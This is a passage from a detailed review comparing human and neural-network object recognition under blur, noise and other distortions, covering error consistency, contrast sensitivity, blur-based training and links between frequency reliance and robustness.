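| Uniform noise (w) | not tested | 0.35 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

A blur of 10 pixels halves the amplitude at about 4 cycles per image, far below the octave where noise disrupts people most. People still recognized more than a third of the objects with this blur, so they can use frequencies other than the ones they normally rely on, for photographs as well as letters.

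Geirhos and colleagues tested 52 models in 2021, and the ranking had changed for three of the four distortions:

| Pictures | 2018: three ImageNet networks | 2021: best of 52 models |
|---|---|---|
| Low-pass | people ahead, larger margin | people ahead |
| High-pass | people ahead, larger margin | models ahead |
| Phase noise | people ahead, small margin | models ahead |
| Uniform noise | people ahead, larger margin | models ahead |

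Models were more accurate than people on 12 of the 17 datasets. People did better on low-pass pictures, sketches, outlines, silhouettes and pictures with conflicting shape and texture.

The amount of training data made the biggest difference. A standard ResNet-50 trained on about a million images averaged 0.56 over the benchmark, and one trained on 940 million averaged 0.68. The highest score, 0.83, went to Noisy Student, a convolutional network trained on 300 million images. Adversarial training didn't help. A ResNet-50 scored 0.55 without it and 0.50 when trained against the strongest attacks.

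*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent figures. People average 0.72 on the benchmark, an open version of CLIP scores 0.78, and ViT-22B, a transformer with 22 billion parameters, scores 0.80. Noisy Student had already done better than both models in 2021, so people had lost their overall lead by then. The averages count all 17 datasets equally, so a model can lead overall and still do worse than people on blurred pictures.

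### Distortions meant to be new to web-trained models

Models that learn from the web have probably seen plenty of blurred and noisy pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, easily found such pictures in LAION, a huge collection of web images and captions that many models train on. A high score on the older tests may therefore reflect familiarity with the distortions. They designed six artificial ones that are unlikely to appear online:

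- **Mosaic** replaces each tile of the picture with a small photograph of similar average colour.
- **Vertical lines** redraws the picture as short, bent strokes.
- **Glitched** shifts parts of the picture sideways and separates its colour channels.
- **Luminance checkerboard** makes alternate squares much lighter or darker.
- **Geometric shapes** covers the picture with circles, squares and stars.
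- **Stickers** covers it with small patches of other photographs.

Each distortion has five strengths. The pictures come from ImageNet's validation set and fall into 16 broad categories, which only partly match the earlier ones. Nineteen students completed 11,400 trials in a laboratory. They viewed each picture for 2.5 seconds, at a width of 5 degrees of visual angle, and then had 2 seconds to answer. Each student saw two of the distortions, so only about six people saw each one.

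The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five strengths. "Best vision model" is the highest score among the 16 vision models with published results for each distortion.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best vision model | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 51 | 58 | 54 | 43 | 35 |
| Vertical lines | 44 | 55 | 58 | 45 | 37 |
| Glitched | 71 | 79 | 78 | 65 | 46 |
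| Luminance checkerboard | 53 | 63 | 99 | 80 | 84 |
| Geometric shapes | 34 | 40 | 81 | 54 | 61 |
| Stickers | 29 | 36 | 53 | 37 | 38 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or outperform the best human observers. This is a fair summary, although the best person did slightly better on mosaics and glitched pictures. The strongest single model, a large transformer called EVA, averaged 67.5 percent accuracy over the six distortions, compared with 47 percent for the average person.

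The models' lead is clearest on the luminance checkerboard. The figures for geometric shapes and stickers are less secure because the paper's numbers are inconsistent. For one large transformer, the summary gives 64 percent on geometric shapes and 25 percent on stickers, but the results at the five distortion strengths average 12 and 45 percent. These two distortions also hide about 60 to 93 percent of the object. Li and colleagues suspect that the models use whatever background remains visible, such as water behind a boat, in which case a correct answer is weak evidence that they recognized the object itself.

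The mosaics are the most relevant to spatial frequency because they keep the coarse colours of the original and replace its fine detail with misleading detail. If the published tile sizes are in pixels, the strongest mosaic has 8 tiles across a 224-pixel picture, which can show at most 4 cycles. People also outperformed every model on the strongest version of the vertical lines, which removes local detail too. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024, often named what was in the small inserted photographs and missed the larger picture.

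### What could make the comparison unfair

The networks' training gives them several advantages. Most of the benchmark's photographs come from ImageNet's training set, so many of the networks had already learned from the undistorted originals. LAION-C avoids this by using validation pictures. Training data can also include distortions similar to those in the test. Geirhos and colleagues thought CLIP probably hadn't seen many of their exact distortions, but had probably seen more greyscale and low-contrast pictures than other models.

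Routine alterations to the training pictures also affect accuracy. In the 2021 tests, networks trained with SimCLR, a method that learns without labels, did unusually well on pictures with uniform noise, low contrast or high-pass filtering. SimCLR crops, recolours and blurs its training pictures. Networks trained with labels on pictures altered in the same way did just as well, so the alterations explained the gain. The SimCLR networks didn't do unusually well on low-pass pictures, even though blur was one of the alterations.

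People see blurred objects throughout their lives, whenever something is distant or out of focus, so low-pass pictures are more familiar to them than phase noise. This experience may also partly explain why they outperform networks on blurred pictures.

Geirhos and colleagues showed people each image for 200 milliseconds to make the comparison with feedforward networks fairer, and they acknowledge that people might do better with more time. The benchmark's scores therefore describe recognition at a glance. Brief exposure can't explain the models' lead on the luminance checkerboard, though, because people had 2.5 seconds to look at it.

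The images were displayed only 3 degrees wide, so 60 cycles per image is 20 cycles per degree, which is difficult for people to see. The high-pass filter with σ = 0.7 pixels leaves mainly frequencies above that, and the experimenters did not restore the contrast that filtering removed. At a width of 11 degrees, the same detail would fall at about 5.5 cycles per degree, where human vision is much better. The models' lead on high-pass images may therefore depend heavily on the display, especially since equalizing contrast helped people so much in the experiment by Perfetto and colleagues. In white noise, however, the small display probably helps people, because the eye blurs away some of the finest noise.

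Wolff and colleagues imitated this loss of detail by blurring (σ = 2.5 pixels) the pictures given to the open version of CLIP. Its accuracy fell from 0.78 to 0.72, the human average, which suggests that access to finer detail could account for the model's lead. The result doesn't independently confirm this, however, because they chose the blur level that made the model's errors most like people's, and errors can match closely only when accuracies are similar.

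Practice has a smaller and less certain effect. Participants in the 2021 study had 320 practice trials with feedback, all on undistorted pictures. In most of the filtering and noise experiments, they then saw 1,280 pictures with a single type of distortion, at mixed strengths and without feedback. They could get used to the distortion during the session, while the networks stayed fixed. Lapses lower people's measured accuracy. In the 2018 study, participants failed to answer in time on about 2 percent of trials, which counted as errors.

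The benchmark's selection of conditions also favours people in comparisons of accuracy. It leaves out every distortion level at which people's average accuracy was below 20 percent, because comparing errors makes little sense when people are guessing. This removes the levels where a network could have had its largest lead.

### Where people still have an advantage

The evidence that people outperform networks is best for strong blur. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023) reports that no network came close to human robustness to low-pass filtering, not even the two that beat people on the benchmark as a whole. Xu and colleagues (2026) compared people with 31 models, some trained on pictures with captions, and grouped the distortions by how difficult people found them. Models usually did better than people on undistorted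 or very lightly distorted pictures, but people often did better under strong blur, which caused particular trouble for convolutional networks.

This advantage is in generalization, because networks trained on blurred pictures can recognize them better than people do. People are better at recognizing a heavily blurred duck as a bird after seeing mostly sharp ones. Saying that people "often" have this advantage is a weaker claim than the one from 2023, and their lead may be shrinking.

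There is no comparable evidence of a remaining advantage in uniform noise or phase noise. The comparison is harder to judge for high-pass pictures, because models do better under the benchmark's conditions, but a fair test would need larger pictures with equalized contrast.

People may keep a larger advantage on pictures that require them to join small cues into a whole. In *GestaltBench* (2026), two people and three vision-language models named what they saw in the same 60 pictures. The people averaged 67 percent, compared with 30 percent for Qwen3.7-Plus, 28 percent for GLM-5V-Turbo and 18 percent for GPT-5.5. Two people are a very small sample, and the result varies with the kind of picture. In the wider study, people scored 89 percent on one family of pictures and the best model scored 18 percent, but on another family the best model scored 88 percent and people scored 71 percent. None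 of these comparisons tested the largest commercial models of 2026 on the benchmark's blurred pictures, so the human lead under strong blur may not extend to them.

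## Whether blurring the input makes models err like people

The best models now match or exceed people's average accuracy on distorted pictures, but an average doesn't show which pictures they get wrong. If a model relied on the same frequencies as people, it should get many of the same pictures wrong. In 2026, Wolff and colleagues made a model's errors much more like people's by blurring its test images. They used this result to challenge an earlier explanation of why the image generator Imagen makes unusually human-like errors. The result also seems to conflict with the masking experiments, because the blur removes most of the octave that people appeared to rely on.

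### Error consistency

In *Beyond accuracy* (2020), Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann introduced error consistency, which measures how far two observers err on the same pictures. It uses a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp)

Here p_obs is the share of pictures that both observers get right or both get wrong. The share expected by chance, p_exp, depends on their accuracies p₁ and p₂:

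p_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

A kappa of 0 means that the two observers agree no more than expected by chance, and a kappa of 1 means that they err on exactly the same pictures. The table shows the calculation for a person and a model that see the same 100 pictures.

| Person correct | Model correct | Errors shared | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 4 | 68% | 68% | 0 |
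| 80 | 80 | 12 | 84% | 68% | 0.50 |
| 80 | 80 | 20 | 100% | 68% | 1 |
| 80 | 95 | 5 | 85% | 77% | 0.35 |
| 80 | 100 | 0 | 80% | 80% | 0 |

A difference in accuracy between the model and the person limits how high kappa can be. In the fourth row, the person misclassifies every picture that the model misclassifies, but kappa is only 0.35 because the person also makes 15 other errors. A model that makes no errors has a kappa of 0 with anyone who makes some. A very accurate model can therefore look unlike people just because it makes few mistakes.

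Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that, for two equally accurate observers, kappa equals the share of answers one would have to copy from the other if it answered the rest independently.

Kappa ignores which wrong answer was given, so a person who mistakes a bird for an airplane counts as agreeing with a model that mistakes it for a knife. Geirhos and colleagues treat consistent errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy, because two observers might find the same pictures hard for different reasons. When they compared 16 ImageNet networks with people in 2020, the networks agreed with one another more than the people agreed with one another. Agreement between networks and people was close to zero on line drawings and on pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture.

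The measure is also noisy. In a simulation by Klein and colleagues, 400 trials gave a 95 percent confidence interval about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines. They recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer, but each condition of the model-vs-human benchmark has only 160 to 640 images. When they resampled the benchmark's data, people still agreed with each other more than with any model, but each model's confidence interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking.

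### Imagen and its small pictures

Imagen is a diffusion model, which learns to generate pictures by removing noise from them. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) turned it into a classifier in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*. They added noise to a test picture and had Imagen restore it once for each category, with prompts such as "A bad photo of a dog". The answer was the category whose restored picture was closest to the original over various amounts of noise. They did the same with Stable Diffusion, another diffusion model, and used a similar method for Parti, a generator that builds pictures piece by piece.

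On the benchmark, Imagen reached an error consistency of 0.31 with people, the highest of any model at the time. Its shape bias was 0.99, meaning that on pictures combining one object's shape with another's texture, it chose the shape in 99 percent of the decisions that matched either one. Jaini and colleagues took the results as evidence that generative models are among the best models of human object recognition.

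Across 60 models, models that recognized blurred pictures better tended to have a higher shape bias (r = 0.59). Jaini and colleagues suspected that the noise in diffusion training hides fine texture and pushes a model towards coarse shape. To test this, they trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on pictures with this noise added. When the test pictures were noisy too, its shape bias rose from 0.21 to 0.78. But its error consistency fell from 0.21 to 0.18 and its accuracy from 0.56 to 0.43, so the noise made the network rely more on shape without making its errors more like people's.

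Wolff and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. The version of Imagen in the 2023 study accepts only pictures of 64 by 64 pixels, so Jaini and colleagues had to shrink every test image. A picture that small can hold at most 32 cycles from side to side, so shrinking acts as a low-pass filter. Wolff and colleagues tested OpenCLIP, the open version of CLIP, which learned from captions rather than by generating pictures. They shrank each test picture to 64 by 64 pixels and enlarged it again. In a second test, they used a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation (σ) of 2.5 pixels. They did not change the model in either test.

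| Observer | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Imagen, 64-pixel input | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| Stable Diffusion, 512-pixel input | 0.26 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Parti, 256-pixel input | 0.23 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| OpenCLIP, sharp pictures | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| OpenCLIP, pictures shrunk to 64 pixels | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| OpenCLIP, blurred pictures | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
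| OpenCLIP, learned filter | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.73 |

Shrinking the input images was enough to raise OpenCLIP's error consistency with people above Imagen's, and blurring them closed half the gap between Imagen and people. Low-pass filtering also raised error consistency in almost all the other models that Wolff and colleagues tested, but beyond some point more blur lowered it again.

The other two generators, Stable Diffusion and Parti, received larger pictures, and their errors were no more human-like than those of OpenCLIP on sharp pictures. Only the generator with tiny inputs made more human-like errors. This favours Wolff and colleagues in the dispute over error consistency, although the three generators also differ in design, size and training data, as Jaini and colleagues acknowledge.

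Stable Diffusion and Parti reached shape biases of 0.93 and 0.92 without small inputs, so something about these models or the way they classify also favours shape. Shape bias is weaker evidence of human-like vision, because blurring a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin removes most of the skin's texture and leaves the model little to follow except the cat's outline. The score also ignores every picture on which the model chose neither category.

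The experiments show that shrinking is enough to make another model's errors more human-like than Imagen's, but they don't rule out a contribution from generative training. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, tried to isolate that contribution by training 11 versions of one network that differed only in the relative weight they gave to classifying pictures and to modelling what pictures look like. On each of six comparisons with people, including error consistency, the best version used a mixture of the two. This suggests that some generative training can help when everything else is equal. But only two of the 11 versions weren't mixtures, so random scores would put a mixture first on all six comparisons about 30 percent of the time. The stronger evidence is that the best versions often lay near an even mixture.

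### Is the gain more than a loss of accuracy?

Going by the averages, better-matched accuracy explains little of OpenCLIP's gain in error consistency (kappa). Blurring lowered the model's accuracy from 0.78 to the human average of 0.72, and unequal accuracies limit how high kappa can go. But even with that gap, kappa could have reached 0.84, far above the 0.28 that OpenCLIP scored on sharp pictures. If the model had lost the same six points through random mistakes, kappa would have fallen to about 0.24. Since it rose instead, the blur must have caused errors mainly on pictures that people also find hard. This calculation is rough because the benchmark computes kappa separately for each condition, where the accuracies can differ by more.

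In Wolff and colleagues' tests, high-pass filters sharply lowered both accuracy and error consistency. They also used a program to search for the filter that would make OpenCLIP's errors most like people's. The program could strengthen or weaken each frequency and orientation separately, and the filter it found mostly passes low frequencies.

The learned filter's score of 0.38 is probably too high for new pictures. The filter has 12,544 adjustable values, and Wolff and colleagues fitted and tested it on the same set of fewer than 12,000 images. They limited overfitting by keeping the filter smooth and most of its values small. The filter's 0.01 lead over the simple blur is also too small to mean much, because the measure is so noisy.

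Models could still err more like people. Wolff and colleagues calculated that the best possible set of answers would reach an error consistency of 0.67 with an accuracy of 0.67. This error consistency is higher than the 0.43 between people because each person makes some errors that nobody else makes, and a model could avoid those while sharing the common ones.

### Contrast sensitivity as an explanation

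Wolff and colleagues argue that the blur works because human vision does something similar. The contrast sensitivity function describes how faint a grating can be before a person stops seeing it. When people view a grating for a long time, they are most sensitive at around 3 cycles per degree. Sensitivity falls at higher frequencies because the eye's optics blur fine detail and the retina has a limited number of receptors. It also falls at lower frequencies, which makes people less sensitive to gradual changes in lighting. When pictures are shown briefly, the peak moves to lower frequencies and the curve looks more like a low-pass filter.

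Wolff and colleagues used measurements published in 1979 to estimate the sensitivity curve for the benchmark's viewing conditions (200 milliseconds at a width of 3 degrees). A Gaussian blur of about 2.5 pixels fitted the curve best, the same blur that had worked best on the benchmark. Filtering the pictures with the sensitivity curve gave an error consistency of 0.365, statistically indistinguishable from that of the best blur.

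The match is striking, but the fit provides little evidence about the finer frequencies because Wolff and colleagues weighted each frequency by its energy in natural images. Two thirds of the weight lies below 1 cycle per degree, or 3 cycles per image, and less than 2 percent lies in the octave from 28 to 56 cycles per image. They report that other weightings gave similar results. The score of 0.365 is better evidence because it comes from the curve itself rather than from this fit.

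A more basic objection is that the sensitivity curve describes patterns people can barely see. When a pattern's contrast is well above the threshold, it looks about the same at every frequency, an effect called contrast constancy. Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025) criticize earlier studies for applying the curve to clearly visible patterns as well as faint ones, in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics*. If constancy holds for photographs shown for 200 milliseconds, filtering them with the curve weakens detail that people would see at nearly full contrast. Much of the fine detail in photographs is faint, though, so the curve may still describe roughly which details people lose.

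The explanation also assumes that, without blur, the models have sensitivity curves like those of people with unlimited viewing time. Wolff and colleagues cite earlier work that found this similarity in networks. Blurring the input would then make a model's sensitivity more like that of a person who gets only a glance. The 2025 tests provide only limited support for this. Cai and colleagues compared how 45 models, including versions of OpenCLIP and DINOv2, a model trained without labels, responded internally to a faint pattern and to a plain grey field. None of the models followed the human curve. DINOv2 was most sensitive at intermediate frequencies, as people are, but OpenCLIP responded very unevenly across frequencies. The models came closer to people on contrast masking, which measures how much one pattern hides another.

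A model has no viewing distance, so these comparisons required choosing how many pixels count as one degree of visual angle. Cai and colleagues chose 60, which they acknowledge is arbitrary. A different value would move a model's whole curve towards higher or lower frequencies.

Hernández-Cámara and colleagues found that none of the multimodal language models they tested matched both the shape and overall height of the human curve. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL had the curve with the most human-like shape, but it tied for the largest combined error in height and shape. LLaVA-1.5 had the smallest combined error, but the shape of its curve was much less human-like. Blurring may still give OpenCLIP an input closer to what people see at a glance, but the assumption that OpenCLIP starts with a human-like curve is doubtful.

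### The blur and the human channel

A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of σ pixels multiplies the amplitude at each frequency f, in cycles per pixel, by exp(−2π²σ²f²). On a 224-pixel image, 28 cycles per image is 0.125 cycles per pixel. With σ = 2.5, the exponent at that frequency is −1.93, which leaves 15 percent of the amplitude. At 56 cycles per image, the exponent is −7.7, which leaves about 0.05 percent.

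| Frequency (cycles per image) | Amplitude left after the blur |
|---|---|
| 7 | 89% |
| 14 | 62% |
| 20 | 37% |
| 28 | 15% |
| 40 | 2% |
| 56 | 0.05% |

The blur that makes a model err most like people leaves only about 0.3 percent of the energy between 28 and 56 cycles per image in a picture with a typical natural spectrum. Subramanian and colleagues found that noise in this octave disrupts people most, which suggests that people rely on a band that this blur almost entirely removes.

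Differences between the experiments might explain this, but no study has tested that directly, so the following is inference. At the benchmark's width of 3 degrees, human sensitivity in this octave is fairly low. The online participants in the masking study probably saw larger pictures, since a 224-pixel picture on an ordinary monitor is about 6 degrees wide from 57 centimetres away. Yancy and colleagues found that halving a picture's width lowers the centre of the channel by a third of an octave in cycles per image. Going from 6 degrees to 3 would move the centre from 40 to about 31 cycles per image, where the blur still removes 91 percent of the amplitude. The online pictures would have had to be about 39 degrees wide for display size alone to bring the centre down to 17 cycles per image, where half the amplitude survives. Display size therefore explains only a small part of the conflict.

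Viewing time could also matter, because brief viewing favours lower frequencies and the masking study had no time limit. But the channel was about as wide when Yancy and colleagues limited viewing to 200 milliseconds. Wolff and colleagues did not test longer viewing. They expected that with more time people would make fewer errors and a larger share would be lapses of attention, which would make error consistency hard to interpret.

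A more promising explanation is that the 2023 estimate of the human channel was too high. The 2026 reanalysis of the same data puts the channel's centre between 14 and 19 cycles per image, where the blur leaves about 40 to 60 percent of the amplitude. If that estimate is right, most of the conflict disappears, because the blur would keep much of what people use and remove the finer detail that only the model uses.

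Both findings could also be correct, because they measure different things. Masking shows which frequencies people rely on when the whole picture is available, while error consistency shows only which pictures are hard. A bird whose outline blends into a branch may be difficult both for a person who looks at fine contours and for a model that receives only coarse shapes. Some of the benchmark's pictures also contain added noise, much of which the blur removes, though error consistency rose for the other distortions too. Repeating the masking experiment on OpenCLIP with blurred inputs would show whether the blur gives the model a narrow channel like people's or only similar errors.

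### Training on blurred pictures

Another approach is to include blurred pictures in training, much as people encounter blur in everyday life, and then test the networks on sharp pictures. Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, trained eight convolutional networks in three ways. One version was trained only on clear pictures, another mostly on clear ones, and the third equally on five levels of blur, from none to σ = 8 pixels.

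Training with strong blur shifted the networks' preference towards lower frequencies and raised their shape bias considerably, though not to the human level. It also made their internal responses more like activity in the early visual areas of people and monkeys. But it didn't improve predictions of activity in monkeys' V4 or inferior temporal cortex, the later areas most closely associated with recognizing objects.

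Wolff and colleagues reported that blur-trained networks had only slightly higher error consistency than standard ones, still well below 0.2. This is probably because training on blurred pictures teaches a network to recognize them, while blurring the test images removes information. A blur-trained network still receives all the fine detail of a sharp picture at test, and it may succeed on blurred pictures where people fail. The comparison with OpenCLIP isn't exact, because Jang and Tong's networks were smaller and learned from far fewer pictures.

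*Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* also found that training on a mixture of sharp and blurred pictures worked best for recognizing objects across a range of blur, but it found little or no improvement in recognizing global shape. The networks learned features common to sharp and blurred pictures but did not combine coarse and fine information as the human visual cortex does.

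Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, imitated more of human development. Their training pictures changed over time as a child's vision does between birth and the age of 25, with gradual improvements in sharpness, colour and sensitivity to contrast. They also trained networks with only some of these changes:

| What improved during training | Shape bias |
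|---|---|
| Nothing (sharp, full-colour pictures throughout) | 0.34 |
| Sharpness | 0.41 |
| Sharpness and colour | 0.44 |
| Contrast sensitivity | 0.73 |
| All three | 0.85 |

Contrast sensitivity mattered far more than blur, though each figure for a partial version comes from a single trained network. Lu and colleagues conclude that earlier research focused too much on blur. But the two may overlap, because the contrast step applies a threshold to the picture's frequency components, and fine components are usually the weakest. If the threshold removes weak components, it will remove mostly fine detail, much as a low-pass filter does, but keep strong edges.

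Making the shape bias more human-like sometimes reduced accuracy. On a collection of 565 everyday categories, the standard network was 63 percent accurate with a shape bias of 0.34. A mild version of the diet raised these to 65 percent and 0.70, while a stronger one reached a shape bias of 0.83 but lost about four points of accuracy. The diet also improved shape recognition beyond pictures with mixed shape and texture. When Lu and colleagues tested networks on abstract shapes hidden in the layout of a scene, their most shape-biased network found 36 percent of the shapes, compared with 9 percent for a standard network and 21 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

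Studies disagree about whether the order of the training pictures matters. When Lu and colleagues shuffled the stages of development, shape bias was markedly lower, but *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* found little benefit in going from blurred to sharp. Raj, Prajaapat and colleagues (2025), in *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, argue that order matters. They blurred all the pictures at first, reduced the blur in steps over the first fifth of training, and then used mostly sharp ones. This lowered the average error on distorted pictures by up to 8.3 percent on CIFAR-10 and 4.4 percent on a 100-category version of ImageNet.

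Raj and colleagues' networks lost the ability to recognize blurred pictures once training moved on to sharp ones, so the researchers kept mixing earlier levels of blur back in. By their formula, a fifth of the pictures in the final stage were still blurred. Some of the benefit may therefore come from mixing blurred and sharp pictures, as in the networks of Jang and Tong, rather than from starting with blur.

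## Whether frequency reliance explains robustness

Changes that people barely notice can make a network fail, and people and networks also seem to rely on different frequencies. Many researchers suspect that these differences are connected, and that a network using the same frequencies as people would be harder to fool. One version of this hypothesis, based on the human channel, predicts that networks with narrower channels are more robust. Another, based on low frequencies in general, predicts that networks are more robust if they rely more on coarse structure.

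Robustness can mean resistance to corruptions such as fog and noise, or to adversarial perturbations. Evidence about one isn't enough to draw conclusions about the other, because adversarial training can sharply reduce accuracy in fog.

### Channel width across many networks

In the 2023 masking study, Subramanian and colleagues found that networks with narrower channels tended to have a higher shape bias. Bandwidth alone explained 29 percent of the variance in shape bias across their networks. Adding the channel's centre and peak sensitivity raised this to 51 percent. People had the narrowest channel and the highest shape bias, which fits the trend.

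Bandwidth did not, however, predict adversarial robustness across all the networks, partly because most of them failed under attack, which left little variation to explain. Among the adversarially trained networks, the three channel measures explained 66 percent of the variance. But that group contains at most ten networks, and three unrelated measures would explain about a third of the variance in a group of ten by chance. The networks with wider channels were also more robust, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge this but still suggest narrowing the channel, and they leave open whether the relationship is causal.

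Darvishi-Bayazi and colleagues found better support for the hypothesis in their 2024 test of more than 1,200 models. They compared bandwidth with average accuracy on the 17 datasets of the model-vs-human benchmark, most of which contain distorted pictures. Models with narrower channels tended to be more accurate (r = −0.4), while shape bias was a much weaker predictor (r = 0.13). Bandwidth accounts for 16 percent of the variance in accuracy, however, and the models also differed in size, design and training data. The two measures overlap as well, because bandwidth comes from a test of tolerance to noise and the benchmark includes noisy pictures.

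### Low frequencies in robust networks

Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023), in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, began with two networks trained partly to imitate the primary visual cortex (V1) of mice or monkeys. The mouse version was trained to match how similar the responses of mouse V1 are to different pictures, and the monkey version was trained to predict the responses of monkey V1. An attacker had to make changes about 2.3 times as large to fool the mouse version as to fool an ordinary network, and about 1.4 times as large to fool the monkey version.

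To see which frequencies the networks relied on, Li and colleagues built hybrid images from the low frequencies of one picture and the high frequencies of another. They raised the boundary between the two until the network was equally likely to give either picture's label. A network that relies more on low frequencies reaches this point at a lower boundary. The ordinary network reached it at 53 percent of the highest frequency a picture can hold from side to side, and the mouse version at 37 percent. The monkey version shifted less, from 43 to 38 percent, and the spectrum of the perturbations that fooled it barely changed. Li and colleagues suggest that monkey V1 also encodes robust features that aren't low-frequency.

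They found the same preference in networks that other researchers had made robust without brain data. On CIFAR-10, all the robust networks relied more on low frequencies than the ordinary ones did, whether they had been built to resist corruptions or adversarial attacks. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports a related result, that the preferred frequencies of single units were closer to those of macaque V1 in robust networks than in non-robust ones.

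Li and colleagues also tested the idea directly by blurring a network's input by a fixed amount during both training and testing. A blur with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels made a CIFAR-10 network about as robust as more elaborate methods did. Accuracy on corrupted pictures was highest at an intermediate amount of blur.

The pattern was weaker on ImageNet. Two adversarially trained networks relied more on low frequencies than the ordinary network but were less accurate on corrupted pictures, probably because they were also much less accurate on clean ones.

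A fixed blur weakens any fine perturbation before it reaches the rest of the network, which is different from learning to use coarse structure. Shao and colleagues also object that the blur changes the gradients that attacks follow, which could make them less effective. Li and colleagues partly guarded against this by letting gradients pass through the blur and by running several attacks and keeping the smallest successful perturbation.

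A network can also be robust to fine perturbations without being robust in general. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) tested leading ImageNet defences with attacks restricted to low frequencies and found that the defended networks were roughly as vulnerable as undefended ones.

### Why strong signals are safer

The toy observer from the first section shows how low frequencies could help against an attacker. Its signals S are again 4 in the low band and 1 in the high band. For weights W, the smallest change to the signals that brings its score down to zero has the size

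d = (W₁S₁ + W₂S₂) / √(W₁² + W₂²)

| Weight on the low band | Weight on the high band | Smallest change that fools the observer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 1 | 4.1 |

An observer that relies on low frequencies, where the signal is strong, is much harder to fool than one that relies on high frequencies, where it is weak. The observer that is hardest to fool uses both bands, weighted by signal strength, so restricting it to one band brings no benefit. This is only a rough guide for deep networks, but it gives a reason to expect some benefit from low frequencies, though not from a single octave in the middle of the spectrum.

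### One architecture, 48 kinds of training

Gavrikov and Keuper suspected that some earlier correlations arose because researchers had compared networks with different designs. In 2024 they tested 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in training. They measured reliance on low frequencies as accuracy on low-pass pictures divided by accuracy on intact ones, and reliance on high frequencies as the same ratio for high-pass pictures. They compared these scores, and the channel measures, with four kinds of performance.

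| Property of the network | Ordinary photographs | Corrupted or unusually hard photographs | Sketches, cartoons and other renditions | Adversarial attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better on low-pass pictures | little or no link | little or no link | little or no link | more robust |
| Better on high-pass pictures | more accurate | more accurate | more accurate | less robust |
| Narrower channel | more accurate | more accurate | weak link | less robust |
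| Centre of the channel | no link | no link | no link | no link |

No property predicted all four. The low-frequency hypothesis held only for adversarial attacks, where the narrow-channel hypothesis failed. The channel results also depended on changes that Gavrikov and Keuper made to the masking test. With the original 2023 procedure, they found no reasonable correlations except among adversarially trained networks.

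The benefit of high frequencies is easy to overstate. Even the network that did best on high-pass pictures recognized only 9 percent of them on average, and across networks the gains levelled off once a network could recognize a few of these pictures. Gavrikov and Keuper warn that such networks may be exploiting frequency shortcuts. The cut-offs were about 11, 22, 33 and 45 cycles per image, so the high-pass pictures kept much or all of the human channel, the octave from 28 to 56 cycles per image. A network that used this channel could therefore count as relying on high frequencies.

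The study also found that shape bias and reliance on low frequencies are distinct, although researchers often treat them as one. Networks that did better on low-pass pictures usually had a higher shape bias (r = 0.66), but there were exceptions. A network trained on pictures with replaced textures had a shape bias of 0.81 and a low-frequency score of 0.56, while the original ResNet-50 had a shape bias of only 0.21 and a higher low-frequency score of 0.63.

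These results are all correlations, and the adversarially trained networks often followed a different trend from the rest. Those networks were also very similar to one another, with the same training settings apart from the attack. Gavrikov and Keuper therefore say they can neither prove nor reject a causal effect.

### Training networks to use particular frequencies

An intervention is a better test of cause. In *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021) penalized a network during training if its output for a picture differed from its output for a low-pass version. In a second experiment, they added a similar penalty for a high-pass version. The table gives their best accuracy under attack with each method.

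| Training penalty | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | Ten groups of ImageNet categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-pass or high-pass version alone | 41% | 0% | 0% |
| Both versions together | 30% | 12% | 36% |

The low-pass penalty worked only for house numbers, which a network can read mainly from low frequencies. In the other two datasets, useful information is spread across the spectrum, and only the double penalty helped. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) likewise conclude that the frequencies of adversarial perturbations depend on the dataset.

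In the best ImageNet result, the low-pass version kept frequencies up to 40 cycles per image and the high-pass version kept those above 20. Both therefore contained frequencies from 20 to 40, which overlap with the human channel. That might be a reason for the gain, but other settings with an overlap gave no robustness.

Similar training has done little to improve robustness to corruptions. *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) trained a network to respond similarly to CIFAR-10 pictures and their blurred versions. Its accuracy on corrupted pictures rose by 0.27 percent overall but fell by 1.91 percent on noisy ones. *FastDINOv2* (2025) tested a vision transformer that learned from low-frequency pictures first. It scored 46.6 percent on corrupted pictures, about the same as a conventionally trained version with 50 more passes through the data (46.8 percent). The curriculum saved training time,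 but the comparison provides no evidence that starting with coarse structure made the final network more robust.

### Networks guided by the human brain

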